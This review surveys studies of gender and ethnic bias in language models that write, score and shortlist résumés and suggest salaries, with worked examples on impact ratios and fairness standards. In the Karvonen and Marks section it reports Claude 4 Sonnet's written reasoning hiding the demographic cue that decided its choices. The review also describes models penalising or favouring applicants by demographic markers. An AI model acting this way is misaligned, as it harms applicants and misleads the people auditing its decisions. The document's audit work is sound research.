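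A more common explanation is that developers train models to avoid visible discrimination. A model first picks up associations from its training text. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* notes that even much simpler programs, which learn word meanings only from neighbouring words, reproduce associations that people show in psychological tests. In later training, a person who checks answers can easily spot a model that rejects a woman in favour of a man with an identical résumé. But nobody would object to a single résumé in which a woman graduated in 2019 instead of 2018, because the pattern appears only across thousands of résumés. Training could therefore correct or overcorrect a model's decisions without changing the careers it invents.

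This explanation is a hypothesis. A direct test would measure the same model's decisions and invented careers before and after this later training. None of the scoring studies described here does that, but other experiments test parts of the explanation.

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) comes closest to testing whether associations remain after training. It tracks two Llama 3.2 models through successive steps of alignment training, in which developers teach a model to give acceptable answers. Explicit bias fell in both models, almost to zero in the larger one, while implicit bias stayed roughly stable. However, the models are small, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and having an implicit association is not the same as giving an invented applicant a shorter career.

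*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compares models' hiring decisions before and after alignment training. The training strengthened the advantage for women and reduced, but did not remove, a penalty for disabled candidates. This supports the idea that later training helps produce the preference for women. The effects were weak before alignment training, but that may partly be because a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions is less affected by everything in the file, including the name.

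Gao and colleagues also attribute the change since GPT-3.5 Turbo to later training. Their evidence is less direct, because the newer models also differ from it in size and training data. The small open models in India further complicate this explanation, because they had also been trained to follow instructions and most still favoured men.

### Tests that a model passes

The evidence that a model can pass one bias test and fail another is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of why. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), the published version of their 2024 study, Bai, Wang and colleagues first gave GPT-4 several standard bias tests. The model treated different groups almost alike in 70 yes-or-no decisions and wrote about them with similar sentiment and emotion in response to an established set of open-ended prompts.

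The word-association task gave very different results. In one run, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black". *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports the same contrast with the words "transgender" and "cisgender". The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases they paired negative words with "transgender".

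GPT-4 appeared fair in open-ended writing, which weakens the case for generation probes as a general method of finding hidden bias. The test measured sentiment and emotion, so it would have missed a bias that showed up as a shorter career or a less senior job. A generation probe can find a bias only if the researcher asks for text in which the bias can appear and measures the feature that would reveal it.

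Bai and colleagues also checked whether the associations predicted decisions. They had GPT-4 sort the words and then make a related choice, such as which of two people should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on weddings. The odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.7 times as high when the words were sorted in a perfectly stereotyped way as when they were split evenly. But GPT-4 did both tasks in response to one prompt, so after linking Ben with offices and Julia with weddings, it may have stayed consistent with its own list. The connection could be weaker if the decision were made in a separate session.

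### Comparing candidates instead of judging them one at a time

A further experiment by Bai and colleagues helps separate the effect of writing from the effect of comparison. GPT-4 wrote one profile and answered yes or no about one role, instead of profiling two people and dividing two roles between them. It made fewer biased decisions, approving of women studying science 91 percent of the time and of women studying the humanities every time. Since GPT-4 wrote profiles in both versions, the difference came from the comparison rather than the writing.

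Rozado found something similar with CVs. When the 22 models rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men, and no individual model showed a significant gap. If the models had picked whichever CV they rated higher, a difference of that size would have led them to choose the woman at most about 54 percent of the time, but they chose her 56.9 percent of the time.

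A yes-or-no question can hide a model's preference between two applicants because the model may accept both. Suppose a model internally rates one applicant 7.9 and another 8.0. It would say yes to both, but in a direct comparison at temperature 0 it would choose the second every time. The comparison is more sensitive, but it can also make a trivial preference look large. Which format matters more depends on how an employer uses the model.

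Comparison does not always show more bias than scoring. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that contained subtle social and cultural markers. Results were further from the ideal when models scored résumés for a shortlist than when they compared two directly, but the shortlist ideal was stricter. In a direct comparison, a fair model should choose each résumé half the time. For the shortlist, all 41 versions of a résumé had to tie for the top score, so a shift of one point counted as a failure. Asking the models to explain their decisions tended to increase the bias.

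### Adding the details of a real employer

Most scoring probes give the model much less information than an employer would. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (June 2025), Karvonen and Marks tested whether the missing information makes models look fairer than they are. They used real résumés from applicants in information technology and changed only the names. Each model acted as a screening agent and answered yes or no on whether to interview the applicant.

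In the simple version, the gap between Black and White candidates was below 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from a public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every gap favoured Black candidates. The gender gaps followed a similar but usually weaker pattern and favoured women.

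Meta's description included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. When Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases, the gaps stayed about the same size. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in favour of Black and female candidates.

When the models had to reason in writing before they answered, the effect of Meta's details disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that part because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone, which left no gap to measure. In another setting, Claude 4 Sonnet showed a gap of 10 to 11 points. Its decision on 63 résumés depended on the demographic cue, but its reasoning for those résumés never mentioned race or gender.

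These results suggest that a simple prompt can hide a bias that scoring would otherwise reveal. However, both the simple and the realistic prompts included an instruction not to discriminate, so the experiment shows that this instruction stopped working once the prompt contained more detail, not how the models would have behaved without it. In the Japanese experiment, a similar instruction made little difference even without such details, while removing the name eliminated almost the whole gap. Both Rozado and Gao et al. found gaps with simple prompts, so these prompts do not always hide bias.

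Karvonen and Marks also traced the decisions to activity inside the open models. They took a separate set of invented scenarios, averaged the model's internal activity for each group, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction associated with race or gender. While the model judged the résumés, they then changed its activity as follows:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v is a list of numbers describing the activity at one point in the model, u is the direction, with length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The calculation moves the activity along u to that midpoint and leaves the rest unchanged. It reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the résumé had no name and mentioned only an alumni network at a historically Black college.

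The same edit could help explain why scoring and writing tests conflict. Karvonen and Marks used it only on decisions, but researchers could also apply it while a model writes résumés. If women's invented careers then became as long as men's, both biases would depend on the same internal signal, even though they point in opposite directions. The gaps found so far in realistic scoring prompts favour women, so they cannot explain why GPT-4o mini wrote shorter careers for women.

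## Do the written differences affect who is selected?

A difference in the text changes who gets selected only if the reader, whether a person or a program, prefers one version to the other. A classifier could recognise women's German résumés largely by the word "Fachkraft", but an employer might attach no importance to it. Having a year less experience on a résumé could lose an applicant an interview, even if nothing in the résumé indicates gender. Researchers therefore have to test whether the differences in the texts change selection decisions.

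Earlier experiments tested this only in part. Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score the résumés it had invented, but could not separate the effect of the name from that of the career. *Bias in the Tails* passed summaries to a second model. Some applicants' results changed with the name, but no group consistently gained. The most complete test so far is *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 16 November 2026.

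### From writing to shortlisting in one experiment

Six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the American labour market, or 60 per model for each occupation if they were spread evenly. The researchers assigned each applicant's gender at random and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The models then scored the candidates and suggested a salary for each. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the models as Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

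Elass (2024) registered the project in May 2024, before most of these models existed, for a team at Bocconi University under the title *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. The team planned to produce 45,000 CVs, using prompts that described the job seeker as a woman, as a man, or without mentioning gender. Registering a study in advance makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. The public entry lists two main outcomes, gender differences in the CVs and in screening rates. It does not mention salaries, so that part may have been added later.

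In the finished study, the models more often described women as friendly, ready to help colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier trained on the remaining text identified the assigned gender 81 percent of the time. The German leakage study reached similar accuracy for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but the grammar of German job titles may have helped. English has few gendered job titles, so grammar is less likely to explain the 81 percent.

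The 81 percent figure applies to text that these models wrote in an experiment. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that it does not measure how often an employer could guess a real applicant's gender from a résumé. It does not measure harm either, because a classifier uses any word that separates the groups, and a word can separate them perfectly without changing anyone's score.

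### Separating the writing from the judging

A lower score for women could arise when the model writes the résumé, when it judges the résumé, or at both stages. To tell these apart, the researchers had models judge the same document with the stated gender changed. Any difference that remains when the text is identical comes from the judging. Some invented scores for a single occupation show how the arithmetic works:

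| | Judge told the applicant is a man | Judge told the applicant is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé written for a man | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| Résumé written for a woman | 78.8 | 77.8 |

The man with a man's résumé scores 2.2 points higher than the woman with a woman's résumé. Changing only the stated gender on the man's résumé lowers the score by 1.0 point, which is the judging effect. Changing the text as well lowers it by another 1.2 points, which is the writing effect.

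The difference in scores cannot always be divided so neatly between gender and text. If the last score were 77.0, stating that the applicant is a woman would lower the score by 1.0 point on one résumé and 1.8 on the other. The judge's score would then depend on the combination of gender and text, and the share attributed to each would depend on which résumé the calculation started with.

In the real experiment, according to Antipov, both stages contributed, so a woman could lose out when a model wrote her résumé and again when a model judged it. A generation probe would have missed the effect of the judging because it stops at the text, and a scoring probe that used the same résumé for everyone would have missed the effect of the writing.

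When the prompts included specific education and experience, the written differences between men and women became smaller, but the bias in judging remained. Other researchers also found weaker differences in résumés and summaries with fixed facts. Since applicants usually supply their own details, the writing effect in ordinary use is probably smaller than in the baseline experiment. Applicants can also correct a draft before they send it, but they usually don't see the score.

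### Opposite gaps that cancel out

Averaged over all 98 occupations, men and women received almost the same scores. But women scored about 2.7 percent lower in occupations where they hold no more than 10 percent of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80 percent.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on which jobs an audit includes. If the gap changed steadily between these two extremes, it would reach zero in occupations where women hold a little under half of the jobs. The models would appear to discriminate against women in an audit of electricians and mechanics, and against men in an audit of nurses and secretaries.

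Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. It can explain some of the contradictions, since Rozado's 22 models also favoured women more strongly in occupations with more women. But differences between occupations cannot explain the results of the Indian experiment, in which six models saw the same advertisements and still differed widely in how often they chose women.

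Carrasco Farré adds that a model can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. That is possible in principle, but these results don't show it. If the gap ranges from a penalty in some occupations to an advantage in others, the occupations in between should show little of either.

The near-zero average also differs from the project's early results. In December 2024, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) presented work with the same title as the registration. They reported that leading models discriminated against women, and did so more when models both wrote and screened the applications. The disadvantage was already largest in male-dominated occupations. The newer models may explain the change, since Gao and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men and later models did not. A different selection of occupations could have had the same effect.

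### From a score to a place on the shortlist

Even a score gap as small as 2.7 percent can affect who is selected, because a shortlist turns each score into a yes or a no. When the researchers simulated shortlisting, women made the shortlist 4.8 percentage points less often than men in occupations where fewer than 10 percent of workers are women.

How serious that is depends on how many people pass. American regulators use the four-fifths rule as a first check. The impact ratio is

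impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most-selected group

A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is statistically significant, and it can lead to an investigation. If 50 percent of men and 45.2 percent of women pass, the ratio is 0.90, which is acceptable under the rule. If the rates are 20 and 15.2 percent, the ratio is 0.76. A gap of 4.8 points puts the ratio below 0.8 whenever fewer than 24 percent of men pass.

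In practice, the gap in percentage points would also change with the cut-off. Suppose that men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread, that the two groups are equally large, and that half of all applicants pass. A gap of 4.8 points then requires men's average score to be about 0.12 standard deviations above women's. Keeping the scores the same and making the shortlist shorter gives these results:

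| Share of all applicants shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Gap in percentage points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% | 47.6% | 4.8 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 9.0% | 2.1 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 1.2 | 0.78 |

As the shortlist gets shorter, the percentage-point gap between the groups' selection rates shrinks, but the ratio of the lower rate to the higher one falls. The same model with the same scores could therefore pass the four-fifths rule at one employer and fail it at another that interviews fewer people. Readers can't tell whether a model would pass from a probe that reports only average scores, or a percentage-point gap without the underlying rates.

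The simulation does not include a human recruiter. A recruiter who reads the shortlisted files might correct the gap or widen it, but cannot help applicants the system has already filtered out.

### Suggested pay and attempts at correction

The models also suggested lower salaries for women. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the average difference was 1.6 percent, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps between men and women, the difference could reach 3.7 percent, or about $186. Carrasco Farré notes that the average is far below the real pay gap.

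A suggested salary can affect an applicant even if the employer doesn't use AI. A woman who asks a model what salary to request may treat its answer as objective and ask for too little, without knowing that it would have given a man a different figure. Her loss depends on whether she follows the advice and whether the employer would have agreed to more, neither of which the experiment measured.

The result was less uniform when the researchers used men's and women's names instead of stating gender explicitly. In occupations with large pay gaps, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women, but GPT 5.4 suggested higher pay. Real applications almost always contain a name and seldom state the applicant's gender, so the results from explicit statements are an uncertain guide to how any one of these models would treat an ordinary application.

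Telling the models to be neutral hardly helped. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent, whatever the occupation. This increase was over seven times the disadvantage it was meant to correct, and it added to women's existing advantage in jobs they dominate. A single instruction shifts scores the same way in every occupation, so it cannot correct gaps that favour men in some jobs and women in others. Carrasco Farré says that many companies rely on such instructions.

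### Markers that survive anonymisation

An employer can try to prevent bias by deleting names before screening. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (March 2026) tests how far this helps when the rest of the résumé still suggests who the applicant is. The researchers collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore, covering 20 occupations, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one neutral résumé for each description. They told it to include a small weakness, such as a missing secondary skill, so that the test could detect increases in score as well as penalties.

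They then added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. It suggested that the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or White man or woman, and there were five versions for each of these eight groups. For example, a Malay applicant might speak Malay and volunteer at a mosque, while a man might build computers as a hobby and a woman might bake. The work history and qualifications stayed the same.

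The models could easily tell the groups apart. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy for each group:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For Malay applicants, precision is the share of those labelled Malay who are Malay, and recall is the share of Malay applicants whom the model correctly labels. The average F1 across groups ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender, depending on the model.

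Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 with the full section and almost as high with only the languages. When the researchers removed those too, its score fell to 0.130, little better than the 0.10 a model would score with four equally large groups if it gave the same answer for every applicant. Hobbies and activities were the main clues to gender.

Across 18 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, résumés with markers of Chinese and White men tended to do best in the models' decisions. Results differed more between ethnic groups than between men and women of the same group.

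The markers were deliberately stereotyped, and most real résumés would give weaker clues. Some markers could also be useful at work. The researchers excluded jobs that required a particular language, but a model might still reasonably expect a salesperson who speaks Mandarin to reach more customers in Singapore. They checked whether the markers' relevance to the occupation, length or prominence could explain their results. An employer might still defend a preference for a language more easily than one for a hobby.

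This experiment matters for generated résumés because models add such details without being asked. In the experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, GPT-3.5 often listed Spanish for applicants with Hispanic names. If another model later favours or penalises applicants who list Spanish, deleting their names will not stop the effect. But the two experiments used different models, countries and ethnic groups, so together they show how written differences could affect selection, not how often applicants gain or lose by them.

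### Do laboratory tests predict what happens in use?

All the results so far come from tasks that researchers designed. A model's bias in one task may not reliably predict its bias in another, even when both tasks concern gender and occupations.

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) gave seven models short, artificial tests of whether they associated occupations with one gender. The researchers then had the same models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English, and measured the same kind of bias in those texts. The least biased model on the artificial tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than expected by chance.

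With only seven models to compare, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship. It does show that a good result on a short test doesn't guarantee a good result in longer writing. A generation probe that asks for an actual résumé avoids part of this problem, because people do ask models for résumés. But the same doubt applies when somebody uses those résumés to predict how the model will rank candidates.

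*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, was an early attempt to measure bias in practice. The researchers took requests that people had sent to ChatGPT and generated answers under different user names. Another language model compared the answers, so that the researchers did not have to read private conversations. Less than 1 percent of the name-related differences reflected a harmful stereotype. Such stereotypes were more common in long, open-ended answers, especially stories, and in answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

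That low rate of harmful stereotypes in ordinary conversations is compatible with a gap in generated résumés and does not rule out a small but consistent disadvantage in recruitment. The names belonged to the users, and only a small part of their requests involved résumés. The method also looked for stereotypes in individual pairs of answers, where a few months' difference in experience would not look prejudiced.

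Newer evidence also suggests that bias depends on details of the setting. In 2025, Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps in several models' interview decisions when they added a real employer's description. In *Automating inequality?*, changing the cue from an explicit statement to a name reversed GPT 5.4's bias in suggested pay. To learn how its own system behaves, a company would have to test it with its own prompts, vacancies and cut-offs.

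### What four million applications can show

Records of real decisions avoid the problem of artificial tasks. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for other employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

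The pymetrics system assessed applicants with 12 or 16 short online games, rather than using a language model to read their résumés. The games were designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each job, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The classifier gave every applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. The employer then decided whom to interview and usually rejected those who weren't recommended.

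Taken together, the recommendations passed the four-fifths rule. The system recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, for Black applicants, was 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90.

American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, which gave a different result. Among positions with enough data, 10.6 percent showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3 percent against Asian applicants, after a correction for the number of comparisons. Of all applications from Black applicants, 25.87 percent went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 14.74 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, describes these as shares of applicants,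 but the paper counts applications. The summary estimates that 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the system had recommended them at the same rate as those from the most-favoured group.

Pooling can hide such differences, just as averaging over occupations can. Suppose a system recommends 60 percent of Black and 50 percent of White applicants for warehouse jobs, but 40 percent of Black and 60 percent of White applicants for finance jobs. If each group splits its applications equally between the two, the overall rates are 50 and 55 percent, and the impact ratio is 0.91, compared with 0.67 for finance alone.

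Splitting the data by job has a cost, because each comparison then rests on fewer people. The test for statistical significance is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The difference is significant if z is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96. The finance figures give a z of −2.83 with 100 applicants in each group but −1.55 with 30, so in the smaller sample the same impact ratio of 0.67 no longer counts as adverse impact. An employer that fills a few jobs a year may therefore never have enough data to detect a real problem.

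The records are also incomplete, since only 40.2 percent of applicants reported their race. The analysis left out positions where fewer than 30 members of a group reported theirs. If applicants who reported their race differ from those who didn't, the rates for all applicants could be different from the ones calculated.

Bommasani and colleagues also examined what happens when many employers use the same supplier. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were not recommended for any. If each application had failed independently at the overall rate of 41.8 percent, this would have happened to only about 1 person in 6,000. Some of the excess is expected because applicants differ in how well they do in the games and which jobs they apply for. But the system also reused game results for up to 330 days, and 42 of its classifiers served more than one company, so the same poor result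 could count against someone repeatedly. The researchers compared this with the audit by Kline and colleagues, where rejections by different employers were close to independent.

If many employers used the same language model, a gap of a few points could likewise recur at every company an applicant applied to. This is an inference from the structure of the market, because the pymetrics records end in December 2022, before employers could have made much use of current language models. The records also can't be used to check whether the résumé probes are right, because a model that writes shorter careers for women has little in common with a classifier trained on games, except that both are used in hiring.

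A probe can show that a cue caused a difference, but no real applicant gains or loses a job. The pymetrics records show what happened to real applicants but not why, since those applicants differed in much more than race. Adverse impact is a reason to examine a selection procedure, but an employer may still be able to show that the procedure measures something the job requires.

Bommasani and colleagues used the records to calculate how every applicant would have fared at every position, including positions they had never applied to. This was possible because the classifiers always gave the same score for the same input. A company that screens résumés with a language model could do something similar by rerunning its stored applications, once with the original name and once with another, and comparing the shortlists. To test whether written differences affect selection, it could also replace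 each résumé with versions that a model had rewritten under each name. Each application would need several runs, because language models can score the same résumé differently each time.

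## Compared with what is an invented applicant biased?

Most generation probes count any difference between groups as bias. This standard is convenient because the researcher needs only the generated texts, but the same résumés may not count as biased under another standard.

### Three standards

One standard is equal treatment, which requires the texts to be the same on average whatever the demographic cue. Researchers apply it when they compare the months of experience on men's and women's résumés. Another is accuracy, which requires the invented applicants to match the real population. Van der Linden and colleagues used this standard when they compared invented workers with the American workforce. A third is that the text should not repeat stereotypes that demean people or limit what others expect of them. Eloundou and colleagues came close to this standard when they counted only harmful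 stereotypes in ChatGPT's answers.

Equal treatment and accuracy can only be assessed across a large set of texts. A single résumé can contain a demeaning stereotype, but people have to judge what counts as demeaning and may disagree.

Equal treatment and accuracy conflict whenever real groups differ. Let P(x | g) be the share of invented applicants in group g who have some feature x, and Q(x | g) the share of real applicants who have it. For two groups, A and B, the standards require

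equal treatment: P(x | A) = P(x | B)

accuracy: P(x | A) = Q(x | A) and P(x | B) = Q(x | B)

A model can match the real applicants in each group and also describe both groups the same way only if the real distributions are equal, Q(x | A) = Q(x | B). Suppose 60 percent of real applicants in group A speak a second language, and 20 percent in group B. A model that mentions a second language on 40 percent of résumés for both groups is 20 percentage points too low for A and 20 too high for B. If it uses 60 percent for both, it matches group A but is 40 points too high for B. Whatever common rate it uses, the two errors add up to at least 40 points, the size of the real gap.

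Requiring accuracy only for the population as a whole avoids the conflict. If the two groups are equally large, using a rate of 40 percent for both gives the right overall rate, though not the right rate for either group.

Accuracy can also conflict with avoiding stereotypes. Men made up 70.4 percent of American chief executives and legislators in 2024, according to Data USA's page *Chief executives & legislators*. A model that made 70 of every 100 invented executives men would be accurate but would also reinforce the stereotype that executives are men.

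### Spanish and the bachelor's degree

GPT-3.5 listed Spanish on 65 percent of the résumés that Armstrong and colleagues collected for Hispanic names, and far less often on the others. That fails the equal-treatment standard, but the figure may be accurate. In August 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 3,029 Hispanic adults in the United States how well they could carry on a conversation in Spanish (Mora and Lopez, 2023, *Latinos’ Views of and Experiences With the Spanish Language*).

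| Hispanic adults in the United States | Can converse in Spanish at least pretty well |
|---|---|
| All | 75% |
| Born abroad or in Puerto Rico | 93% |
| Born in the 50 states or Washington, D.C. | 57% |
| – with at least one parent born abroad or in Puerto Rico | 69% |
| – with both parents born in the 50 states or Washington, D.C. | 34% |

Armstrong and colleagues chose names that were unlikely to suggest an immigrant, so 57 percent is arguably the fairest comparison, which would make GPT-3.5's figure slightly high. But 80 résumés give a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and more given that there were only eight names, so the result is compatible with both 57 and 75 percent. The survey also measured how many people speak Spanish, and some of them probably leave it off their résumés when the job doesn't require it, so the share on real résumés may be lower.

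The two standards lead to opposite conclusions about signs of immigration. The survey percentages imply that about half of Hispanic adults were born abroad or in Puerto Rico. GPT-3.5 gave foreign work and study to only three of its 80 applicants with Hispanic names, and to none with White or Black names. Those three résumés count as bias if the standard is equal treatment, but three may be too few if the standard is accuracy, although many immigrants arrive as children and have no foreign career to list.

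Even if a model makes invented Hispanic applicants Spanish speakers at the same rate as real Hispanic adults, the result can be unwelcome. In the Pew survey, 78 percent of Hispanic adults said that a person does not need to speak Spanish to be considered Hispanic. Among Hispanic adults who spoke little or no Spanish, 54 percent said another Hispanic person had made them feel bad about it. A model that adds Spanish because of an applicant's surname repeats the expectation that Hispanic people speak it.

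The reverse is true of degrees, where the model treated every group alike but did not match the American workforce. GPT-3.5 gave all 320 applicants a bachelor's degree and nothing higher. In a Bureau of Labor Statistics table for 2009, *Educational attainment for workers 25 years and older by detailed occupation*, a bachelor's was the highest degree of 20.8 percent of workers, while 8.4 percent had a master's and 3.9 percent a doctoral or professional degree. Only a third had a bachelor's degree or more. Even among chief executives, 36 percent had no bachelor's degree. The share of graduates has risen since 2009, but it is still far below 100 percent.

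The prompt may explain part of this, since it asked for an education section, and people who write formal résumés may be better educated than the average worker. Still, a probe that only compares groups would miss the distortion. That distortion can do harm even if it affects every group equally, because anyone who used these résumés to picture a typical applicant would never see a person without a degree.

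### Does the census contradict the age gap?

Guilbeault and colleagues judge bias by accuracy. They treat GPT-4o mini's 1.6-year age gap as part of a wider distortion because census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men.

Their evidence is good for the workforce as a whole. They found no clear difference between the age distributions of working men and women from 2009 onwards. They also compared the share of women in each occupation with the occupation's median age, and found correlations of −0.02 across 536 occupations in 2012 and −0.05 across 594 in 2023, neither significant. But an occupation's median age combines its men and women, so this comparison cannot show whether female cardiologists are younger than male ones, which is the kind of difference the résumé experiment measured.

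The researchers compared men's and women's ages using figures for five broad parts of the economy from 2019 to 2023. Women were older than men every year in sales, services and production, and in two of the years in natural resources and construction. The article doesn't report women being older in the fifth part, management. This probably corresponds to the official category "management, professional, and related occupations", which would cover most of the 54 occupations in the experiment, including professors, cardiologists and astrophysicists. The clearest evidence against an age gap therefore comes from parts of the economy that include few of the experiment's occupations.

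The article says that occupation-level census data with both gender and age were unavailable. That is true of some standard tables, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*, which gives each occupation's median age without separating men and women. But Price (2018), in *New Detailed Data Tables re: Occupation and Education*, reported that the Census Bureau released tables of median age by sex for detailed occupations in July 2018. The Bureau's *Industry and Occupation Data Tables* also lists a version for 2019. The article also reports that age and gender associations in GPT-2 Large predict real age distributions "by gender and occupation", which is hard to reconcile with having no such data.

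The available figures show large gaps in some occupations. Demo Memo's *Median Age of Full-Time Workers* (2018) takes several of these figures from the 2018 tables, which describe full-time workers aged 25 or older in 2016. Data USA gives average ages for 2024 on its page about chief executives and in *Physicians* and *Postsecondary teachers*.

| Occupation | Measure | Men | Women | Men minus women |
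|---|---|---|---|---|
| All full-time workers | Median, 2016 | 44.8 | 45.0 | −0.2 years |
| Dentists | Median, 2016 | 51.6 | 41.6 | 10.0 years |
| Optometrists | Median, 2016 | 50.8 | 35.7 | 15.1 years |
| Physicians | Average, 2024 | 48.5 | 43.5 | 5.0 years |
| Postsecondary teachers | Average, 2024 | 46.7 | 44.3 | 2.4 years |
| Chief executives and legislators | Average, 2024 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 1.6 years |

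The last three rows cover cardiologists, professors and chief executive officers, three of the 54 occupations. In each row, men are older than women by at least as much as in GPT-4o mini's average résumé. These are only three examples, and the categories are broad, so they do not show that the model was accurate. But they do show that particular occupations can have an age gap even when the workforce as a whole has none, because men can be older in medicine and women older in sales.

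GPT-4o mini therefore failed the equal-treatment standard, but nobody has shown whether it exaggerated, matched or understated the real age gaps in these 54 occupations. Researchers could find out by calculating each occupation's gap from census records and comparing it with the gap in the résumés.

Publicity about the study often missed this distinction. Stanford University wrote that there is no evidence of an age gap in employment "broadly speaking", which is fair. But Mother Jones' *It's True* (2025) reported that women were older in the few "professions" with a gap, although the researchers had compared broad parts of the economy. A press release from Nature Asia used doctors as an example of an occupation in which online images make women look younger "despite there being no systematic differences" in the workforce, but female physicians are five years younger than male physicians on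 average.

Even a correct figure for workers may be wrong for applicants. Demo Memo attributes the ten-year age gap between male and female dentists to the arrival of younger women. Women earned 49 percent of dentistry degrees in 2015–16, up from 37 percent two decades earlier. Much of the gap comes from older men who qualified when fewer women did, so it is a poor guide to the ages of male and female graduates looking for their first jobs.

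### Can a stereotype be accurate?

Researchers disagree about how accurate common stereotypes are. According to Guilbeault and colleagues, some argue that a stereotype would not spread so widely unless it captured something observable about a group, while others argue that stereotypes often exaggerate real differences or describe ones that don't exist. Accuracy is hard to assess partly because many stereotypes include a value judgement, such as that one group is superior, which statistics cannot confirm.

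Whether a belief about age is accurate depends on which workers it is supposed to describe, even though everyone has a date of birth. The belief that working women are younger than working men is false for the whole workforce but true for physicians.

People's beliefs can also be accurate in one respect and distorted in another. In November 2023, Guilbeault and colleagues asked 459 Americans to estimate the average ages of people in various occupations. The estimates rose and fell with the real median ages. But some participants had first searched Google for a picture of someone in the occupation, and those who chose a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who chose a man for the same occupation. An occupation has only one average age, so many of these estimates must have been wrong. Participants picked their own images, though, so the difference may partly reflect what they already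 believed.

### Group averages and individuals

Even if a model's figures were right for every group, they would often be wrong for a particular person. Suppose a model lists Spanish at random on 75 percent of résumés for Hispanic names, which is exactly the share of Hispanic adults who speak it. The share of people it gets wrong is

(0.75 × 0.25) + (0.25 × 0.75) = 0.375

The first product is the share of people who speak Spanish but whose résumés omit it, and the second is the share who don't speak it but whose résumés list it. If the model listed Spanish for everyone, its error rate would fall to 25 percent, but it would overstate how many Hispanic people speak Spanish. So matching the population is a different aim from describing as many individuals correctly as possible.

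A large difference in averages may also tell us little about one person. If the ages of male and female physicians each followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 years, and the men were five years older on average, a randomly chosen woman would still be older than a randomly chosen man about 38 percent of the time.

Some people object to such guesses even when they are usually right, because applicants deserve to be judged on their own records. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) analyses screening systems using a related distinction from American employment law. An employer may be able to defend a difference between groups that comes from qualifications the job requires, but not one that comes from stand-ins for group membership, such as a name or address. A model that gives an invented applicant less experience because she has a woman's name is using a stand-in to decide her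 qualifications.

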